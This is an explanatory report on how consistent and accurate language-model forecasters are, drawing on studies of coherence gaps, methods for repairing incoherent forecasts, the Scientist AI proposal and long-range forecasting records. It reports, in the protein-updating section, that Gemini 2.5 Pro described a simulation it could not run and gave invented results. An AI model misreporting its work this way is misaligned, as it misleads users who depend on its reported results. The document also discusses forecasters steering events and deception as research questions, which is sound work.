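*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on problems with exact answers. In one problem, a model has to judge whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. It receives a base rate of 30%, conflicting reports from three news sources, and their track records. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, but the model has to infer which kind each source is.

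Given this evidence, the correct probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This is the law of total probability, which Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence in their list of checks. Potash asks the model for the probability of closure directly, then asks for each of the four numbers on the left in a separate call. Combining the four numbers gives a second estimate of the same probability. The gap between the two estimates is

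gap = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the estimate from the parts.

If a model answered 0.40 directly and its answers for the parts combined to 0.307, the gap would be 0.41 in log-odds. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Other problems concern machine faults and compound claims about invented people and companies, which a model cannot answer from memory. Some problems state every number, while others use only words such as "usually". When the machine-fault and news-source problems stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Gaps were largest on compound claims described in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

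### Random and persistent gaps

Some gaps arise because a model's answers vary at random from one call to the next. To separate this variation from real disagreement between a model's judgments, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 on one question average zero, so averaging over wordings removes the contradiction, whereas gaps of +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6 still average 0.5.

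Three random gaps rarely average exactly zero, so Potash subtracts the amount that chance would leave. The average of three independent values has a third of the variance of a single value, which gives

(persistent gap)² = mean of (average gap)² − (variance between wordings)/3.

In the table, the mean gap is the average size of the gap over 90 problems. The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can push it above the mean gap. The last column gives each model's rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer.

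| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Variation between wordings | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
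| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the probabilities implied by their answers about the parts by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek had substantial persistent gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol had a small persistent gap, which Potash could detect because the model's answers varied little between wordings. The estimate for Opus was zero, but it is less precise, and the data are compatible with a persistent gap of up to 0.14.

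Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap, but GLM's seems to be mostly random, so averaging repeated answers should help more with GLM. This contrast is tentative because their intervals overlap. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems and consistently incoherent on a few.

A fixed correction would not remove most of the persistent incoherence, because the gaps differ in size and direction from problem to problem. The average bias also differs between models, with the direct answers of Haiku and DeepSeek higher on average than the estimates from their parts, and Gemini's lower.

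### When a contradiction signals an error

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, whereas Paleka and colleagues found little correlation across models for the same rule. Gemini's direct answers were wrong by an average of 0.41 log-odds when the gap was at most 0.1 and 1.68 when it was above 0.5. Across the seven models, the error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps of that size and Opus had only four.

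Part of this correlation is arithmetical. Both estimates answer the same question, so the gap between them cannot exceed the sum of their errors:

size of gap ≤ error of direct answer + error of estimate from parts.

A gap of 0.5 between the two estimates means that at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. If their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the gap and the error of the direct answer. The observed correlations are somewhat higher, perhaps because hard problems increase both errors.

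The inequality holds for any subject, so a large gap is a warning even when nobody knows the true probability. The rest of the correlation depends on the models and problems Potash chose and may not carry over to other questions.

A small gap does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose a problem says that a fault "usually" causes low pressure, and Potash used a frequency of 85% to generate the problem. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% will use the wrong number in both its direct answer and its parts, so the two may agree perfectly. GPT-6.1 Sol had a mean gap of 0.08, but its mean error was 0.34. About half of its total error came from answers with a gap of 0.1 or less.

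A gap also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the estimate from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all the problems, it was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. For questions about human populations, however, *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) reports that models often matched human data better when researchers asked about small subgroups and combined the answers than when they asked about the whole population.

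Sometimes a gap exposes a specific mistake. In one of Potash's problems, a table shows how 300 batteries from two production lines performed after slow or fast charging. The model has to estimate how likely a random battery from either line would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. But most of those came from the older line, whose batteries did much better with slow charging, so the figure is too high for a random battery. DeepSeek's answers for the separate lines were correct, and combining them gives the true value of 0.605.

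### Separate chats and shared chats

Real forecasting questions produce more contradictions than Potash's simpler problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) took questions from ForecastBench and wrote logically related versions of them. They tested three models on 30 sets of these questions: ten with an event and its negation, ten with six nested thresholds, and ten with two wordings of the same question.

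When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rules in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

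The test is strict, since any difference counts as a violation, and a series of six thresholds fails if any two answers are out of order. Some rewordings are also imperfect. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" postal voting restrictions and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Neither problem explains contradictions as large as those about Taiwan and Donbas.

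Filbry and colleagues then asked the related questions one after another in the same chat, where the model could see its earlier answers. Violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. This agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's finding that asking about all the events together nearly eliminates incoherence. But a model that has given a blockade a probability of 0.35 can pass by giving the negation 0.65, whether or not 0.35 was a good forecast. Separate chats therefore test the forecast itself better.

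Potash also used separate calls, yet the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models were newer, and the problems were different. A model given a complete set of records can repeat the same calculation in each call, but there is no standard calculation for the chance of a blockade.

Showing a model some of its earlier answers may prevent only some contradictions. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 to forecast state results in the 2020 US presidential election as if they were not yet known. The model had access to only its seven most recent answers. Its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning a given state almost always summed to 1. But in 18.8% of its judgments about two results occurring together, it gave the combination a higher probability than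 at least one of the results alone, compared with 58.5% for people. The questions about single results came first, so GPT-5 no longer had access to most of those answers when it judged the combinations.

### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. They used invented proteins whose properties follow known distributions, so the correct probabilities after each experiment are also known.

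In one example, four proteins start out equally likely. An experiment then returns a value whose probability density is 0.354 under the first protein, 0.012 under the second and practically zero under the others. The first protein's probability should therefore be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 to the first protein and 0.357 to the second when its reasoning mode was off and it had to answer at once. It gave the correct 0.967 and 0.033 with reasoning on.

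In the full test, there were eight proteins and the model chose up to six experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was on average at least 0.30 below an ideal Bayesian forecaster's. With reasoning, models came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal forecaster throughout. Reasoning also helped in a game of twenty questions about animals, where each model's updates were compared with its own judgments about individual questions and animals. Gemma's updates were mostly consistent with its judgments for up to ten questions.

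Reasoning alone was not enough to find probabilities that had no simple formula. In a harder version of the protein test, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method. It could not run one, but it described a simulation anyway and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it ran the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

| Invented protein | Correct probability | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning and code |
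|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

The invented results sum to exactly 1, so they would pass a partition check even though they give 85% to a protein whose true probability is 26%.

Potash found no sign that longer reasoning makes answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus reasoned for only 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while the less coherent Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200. When one wording of a question led to more reasoning than another, the gap was no smaller on average. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' finding, because they compared reasoning with none at all, whereas all of Potash's models reasoned before answering. A model may need to do some calculation but gain little from reasoning further once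 it has done it.

### Supplied evidence and real forecasts

In these constructed problems, the model receives all the relevant evidence. An AI forecaster predicting an election or a war has to decide what evidence to look for, and better reasoning may help less with that. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning improved the conclusions greatly but the choice of evidence only modestly.

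Real forecasters also have to decide how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible outcome. Potash's results suggest how much harder this is than calculation. Across all seven models, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 log-odds when the problem stated every number and 0.69 when it used only words. Part of that increase comes from vague words like "usually", but evidence about real events is often at least as vague.

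Following Bayes' rule exactly can be a disadvantage when a model's assumptions about the world are wrong. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for language models to update on evidence. Heuristics that departed from Bayes' rule often led to better results on later tasks than applying it exactly to the model's own probabilities. This weakness cannot show up in a constructed problem that supplies the correct assumptions.

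Potash's problems also leave out rare events. The correct answers all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because forecasts near 0 or 1 would look coherent too easily. The test therefore does not show whether a model can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

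## What happens when forecasts are made coherent

When a forecaster's answers contradict one another, someone can adjust them until they are consistent, which may or may not make them more accurate. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 2000s, and researchers later tried several ways to make language models more coherent. Most of these methods reduced contradictions, but the models' accuracy improved most with methods that also used more evidence about the events.

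### Weighting people by their coherence

In 2006, Osherson and Vardi proposed replacing a person's answers with the nearest coherent set. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.3 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.9 that it was one of the two. The first two answers should sum to the third, but they sum to 1.1. The nearest coherent answers are about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.97. The distance between the two sets, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.115.

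That distance can also help combine many people's forecasts. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−βd), where d is the distance and a larger β penalizes incoherence more. With β = 10, the person in the example gets a weight of about 0.32, compared with 1 for someone whose answers are perfectly coherent.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked 58 students to judge four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. Both adjusting the answers to make them coherent and giving more weight to the more coherent students improved on a plain average by up to 30% when combined. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting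 people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjustment without weights.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers to measure what the weights contribute. They adjusted everyone's answers first, so any further improvement had to come from the weighting. It reduced the average absolute error by up to 21%, but that was the best result from many combinations of formula, weighting strength and group size, so it probably overstates what a user should expect. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration, and strong weighting tended to favour people who were both coherent and certain.

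Weighting helped much more when students judged one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic than when they saw all four statements on a topic in a row. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying, even when the related statements are 60 questions apart. Someone who doesn't know can still make the answers add up when the statements appear together, so coherence is then a weaker sign of knowledge.

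A student's coherence on other topics was a much weaker guide. Weights based on it produced small gains when the related statements were far apart and almost none when they were together. Coherence seemed to reflect knowing the answer to a particular question more than having good judgment in general.

The largest gain, 38%, came from a different task. In earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues, 2,858 people received statistics about the genes of two invented turtle species and had to work out the missing probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the correct answers on this task, so the skill that makes someone coherent also makes them accurate. Forecasters of real events can apply the rule perfectly and still be inaccurate because they started from the wrong numbers.

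Four of these participants answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent. When coherent forecasters were given much more weight, large groups sometimes did worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of the four. Karvetski and colleagues had already found that weighting worked better when they ignored the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, since people who answer 50% to both satisfy it without knowing anything.

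Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig doubt that coherence matters much. They reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found little sign that incoherence harms people. This is compatible with the weighting studies. Contradictory beliefs may rarely harm the people who hold them, because few people meet a bettor who can exploit the contradictions, but they may still help an outsider tell who knows the answer. Weighting only changes how much each person's forecast counts, so its success does not show that teaching people to be coherent would make them more accurate.

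### Adjusting a model's answers

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a language model's forecasts directly. In their consistency checks, a trader profits from contradictory forecasts by moving the prices to a coherent set, so calculating the profit also produces a coherent set of forecasts. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, writes questions related to the original one, asks the model for a forecast on each, adjusts the forecasts to make them coherent, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question.

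For an event and its negation, the repair averages the two implied probabilities of the event in log-odds. If the model gives 0.7 to the event and 0.5 to the negation, the second answer implies 0.5 for the event, and the repaired forecast is about 0.60.

The repaired forecasts can still contradict one another, because the system adjusts each one using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question. The system averages the first answer with the second to get about 0.55, and the second with the third to get about 0.65. Repeating the procedure shrinks the gap, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. Using all ten rules takes 49 calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million, at an estimated $2,500 per question.

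Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three rules, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. The table shows their results on the news questions after four rounds. Violations are measured as guaranteed profits, and the third column shows the average violation across the rules the system did not use for its repairs.

| Rule used for repairs | Violations of that rule | Average violations of the other rules | Brier score |
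|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.029 → 0.051 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.032 → 0.028 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 → 0.039 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.031 → 0.018 | 0.173 |

The system always became more coherent on the rules it used, but its accuracy improved in two cases and worsened in two. Repairs based on negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation rule but made the forecasts less accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem that some coherent set of forecasts always scores better than an incoherent one, because the theorem is about the total score on all the related questions, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original ones.

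Making forecasts coherent can reduce their total error while making one of them worse, as the election example from Yuan and colleagues shows. With forecasts of 0.40 for a win by at least 1 point and 0.50 for a win by at least 5, the nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast goes from exactly right to 0.05 too high.

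Negated questions may be a poor source of corrections because models answer them less accurately. Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both. In the ArbitrageForecaster experiment, one round of negation repairs worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. If the repair simply averaged each original forecast with the one implied by its negation, the implied forecasts would have had a score of at least 0.223.

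Repairs based on paraphrases average several answers to the same question. Averaging tends to improve forecasts anyway, so the small improvement in the paraphrase row may have little to do with coherence.

### Reconciling forecasts through their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues argue that a method for repairing incoherent forecasts should take into account why the model gave each answer. One forecast about an election may rest on recent polls and another on the state of the economy. A system that reads both explanations can combine the evidence, while a formula that uses only the two numbers can't determine which is more reliable.

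For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower events. The clusters contained about seven questions on average. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each question separately. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, forecasts and explanations in a cluster and revised each forecast by answering "yes" or "no". The revised forecast was the probability the model gave to "yes" divided by the total it gave to "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no" produced a forecast of 0.75.

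They trained the small model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from the original forecasts + 0.33 × contradictions.

The Brier score covers only the original ForecastBench questions, whose outcomes are known. The second term discourages large changes, and the third penalises violations of the negation, partition and nesting rules. The training questions had all resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after both models came out.

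The method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement (p = 0.0012), and reduced the three kinds of contradiction by 82 to 90%. The table compares it with simpler methods and with versions that each lack one component.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and partition | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
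| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the explanations | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

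The two methods that removed every contradiction either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. GPT-5.1 received the forecasts and a list of the rules they had to satisfy, but not the explanations. It produced perfectly coherent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals.

Removing the penalty for contradictions from the full method did not significantly change its accuracy (p = 0.70), and neither did replacing the related questions with ten separate runs of the original question (p = 0.78). Removing the explanations eliminated most of the accuracy gain but preserved nearly all the improvement in coherence. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come mainly from the evidence in the explanations and from training on outcomes. None of the comparisons gave the small model the explanation from a single run, so they do not separate the benefit of training from that of pooling several searches.

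The method's lead over a simple average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Someone who cares only about accuracy might get much of the benefit by averaging ten answers to the same question, without training a second model.

Training for accuracy may improve coherence more than training for coherence improves accuracy. The version without a coherence penalty learned only to predict outcomes and stay near the original forecasts, yet its contradictions fell by 37 to 67%, depending on the rule. Averaging forecasts across runs also improved both accuracy and coherence. Averaging ten independent runs should remove about 90% of any purely random squared error. It reduced the squared gap between a question and its negation by 76%, which suggests that about 85% of that gap was random. For partitions the reduction was only 21%, so about three-quarters of the incoherence persisted from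 run to run and needed another remedy.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build coherence into how an AI system learns about the world. The main proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster called the Predictor, whose training target is the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, favouring simpler ones, and updating on a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule.

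The posterior is a single probability distribution, so a Predictor that matched it exactly would be coherent. It would also have to fit the data, so it could not simply answer 0.5 to every question.

Most of the dataset would record what people said without treating it as true. One entry might be that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. This is meant to separate what is true from what people would say.

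The Predictor could answer a question directly or by using relevant statements proposed by another component, the Explainer, such as "this newspaper is careful". With these statements, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and how likely the event is if the statement is true, then averages. The training objective penalises inconsistencies among these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that it therefore penalises deception, because a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must make the probabilities inconsistent. In Potash's problem about the textile plant, a Predictor that gave closure a probability of 0.10 could not justify it with the correct explanation, which implies 0.307. It would also have to distort its estimates about the newspaper, which affect its answers to other questions.

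The proposal also calls for a forecaster with no stake in what happens. If developers kept whichever version had the lowest error after release, they could select a system that steers events towards its own forecasts. The proposal therefore bars developers from training or selecting a Predictor based on the effects of its forecasts.

Their main safety theorem concerns Predictors that could cause serious harm through many coordinated errors. It states that

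probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but argue only informally that R and C are small.

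Even a perfect Predictor could be wrong about the world, because the posterior depends on the starting assumptions and the available data. The accuracy results apply as data and computation grow without limit. The proposal specifies what the data preparation must achieve but does not give a finished method for it. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model on their objective as an early test, but the paper itself is theoretical.

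A penalty for inconsistency does not determine which answer should change. In Potash's tests of current models, the estimate built from parts was the more accurate one less than half the time. He warns that combining such judgments would carry over errors that repeated sampling cannot remove.

### Optimising against the checks

Training models to be coherent can make their coherence a weaker reason to trust them. Suppose half of a set of models are good forecasters, and 90% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones pass a consistency check. A model that passes has a 75% chance of being good. If developers train every model on the check until 90% of the poor ones also pass, that chance falls to 50%, and the check no longer helps distinguish good forecasters from poor ones.

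This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues raise it as an objection to using their own checks as a training target, and the negation repairs show that the concern is realistic. A user who looked only at the negation rule would have seen violations fall by almost 90% and might have concluded that the forecasts were improving. Similarly, when students in the moon-landing study saw related statements together, they could make their answers consistent without knowing the facts, so coherence became a weaker sign of knowledge.

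One reply is to test the forecaster on rules it was not trained on. In the ArbitrageForecaster results, violations of these held-out rules rose in the two versions whose accuracy worsened and fell in the two whose accuracy improved, so checking them would have exposed the harmful repairs. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from four versions of one small model, two of which used the same negation repairs.

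Yuan and colleagues' experiment does not test this reply, because they measured contradictions using the same three rules whose violations they penalised in training. The test questions were new, so the small model had learned something more general than answers to particular questions. It might still violate the rules for conditional forecasts, which had the strongest link with accuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared models.

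Paleka and colleagues suggest two further defences but tested neither. Developers could choose a few checks at random for each question. A forecaster that can't anticipate the checks has to be coherent more widely, and running a few would take much less computation than running all ten. Developers could also use a second AI system to search for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself, then train the forecaster on its failures. That would make it harder for the forecaster to pass by learning the form of a few standard questions, provided someone confirmed that the new questions had the logical relation claimed for them.

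Neither defence would expose a forecaster that is coherent but uninformed, such as one that treats every basic event as an independent coin toss.

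## Whether a short-range record extends to long-range and unfamiliar questions

The best AI forecasters have roughly matched skilled people on questions that resolve within months. Anyone who cites that record to support a forecast for 2050, or for an event without precedent, assumes that the same skill extends to such questions.

Old forecasts could test this assumption, but few of them are usable. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting* (2019), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of predictions made at least ten years ahead. He found that the predictions were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. Even a precise prediction can be impossible to check if nobody still measures the quantity reliably when the date arrives.

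### Specialists' forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts that can be scored. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. They chose these two subjects because both change slowly, which gives a long-range forecaster a fair chance.

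The table gives the Brier scores. Specialists had worked professionally on the subject, and generalists were well-educated people who had not. The base-rate forecast assigns every case a probability equal to how often the event later happened, so it has the benefit of hindsight.

| Subject and horizon | Share of cases with a change | Base-rate forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
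| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists did much better than generalists. On average, they gave a probability of 0.72 to the changes that happened within 25 years and 0.09 to those that did not, compared with 0.52 and 0.13 for the generalists. Border specialists had no such advantage, and by 25 years neither group did much better than the base rate.

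Nuclear specialists were already slightly ahead at five years and border specialists were not, so someone who checked the scores in 2002 could have guessed which specialists to trust about 2022. But this pattern covers only two subjects, and just one country in the nuclear set, Pakistan, changed its status within five years. The 25-year nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

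They also tested whether people's forecasts were coherent across horizons. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 1% annual risk becomes 63.4% over a century, and someone who gives an event 0.2 within 5 years should give it 0.36 within 10 and 0.67 within 25. The forecasters' answers differed from this constant-risk formula by an average of 0.08. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the more accurate forecasters were also more coherent, since the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. However, their regression found no significant effect of expertise on the size of the differences (p = 0.31).

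The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 11% for the next 25 years and generalists gave 18%. Nobody used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record would not have helped anyone choose between their 100-year forecasts.

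### Comparing scores at different horizons

Raw scores are a poor guide to how fast skill fades. In the table, the nuclear specialists' best score is at five years, yet there they did no better than the base rate. Almost nothing had happened by then, so anyone who gave low probabilities scored well. At 10 years their score was slightly worse, but their error was about two-thirds below that of the base-rate forecast. At 25 years it was about half. The border specialists' improvement on the base rate fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25. (These fractions are rough because the published scores are rounded.)

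The distortion is greater when long-range questions are easier than short-range ones. Suppose a website asks about close elections next month and about dramatic events in the next ten years, of which only 3% happen. A forecaster who knows only how often each kind of event happens would score 0.25 on the elections and 0.03 on the dramatic events, where lower is better. On a chart of accuracy by horizon, this forecaster would appear to predict better ten years ahead than one month ahead. It is fairer to compare forecasts of the same event made at different times, or to measure each forecast against a rival forecast made at the same time.

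Scoring questions before all of them have resolved can also skew the sample of long-range ones. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously by then. The tournament began in 2019, so the questions with the longest deadlines could be among the 69 only if something settled them early.

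### The 2022 tournament's near-term questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to use short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats to humanity, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. If one side had been clearly more accurate on the near-term questions, that would have been a reason to trust its long-range forecasts.

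According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Correlations between individuals' near-term accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

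Such correlations are weak evidence that skill is irrelevant to long-run judgment, because luck strongly affects a score from 38 questions. Suppose only a third of the variation in near-term scores reflected lasting skill, and this skill correlated at 0.3 with some view about 2100. The observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √(1/3) = 0.17, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. Still, the result means nobody can yet use these scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe.

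Individual participants also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

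The largest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

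The specialists did better on AI because they expected faster progress. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology in their own fields as much as better judgment.

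### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

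Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of this happening that year at 5%.

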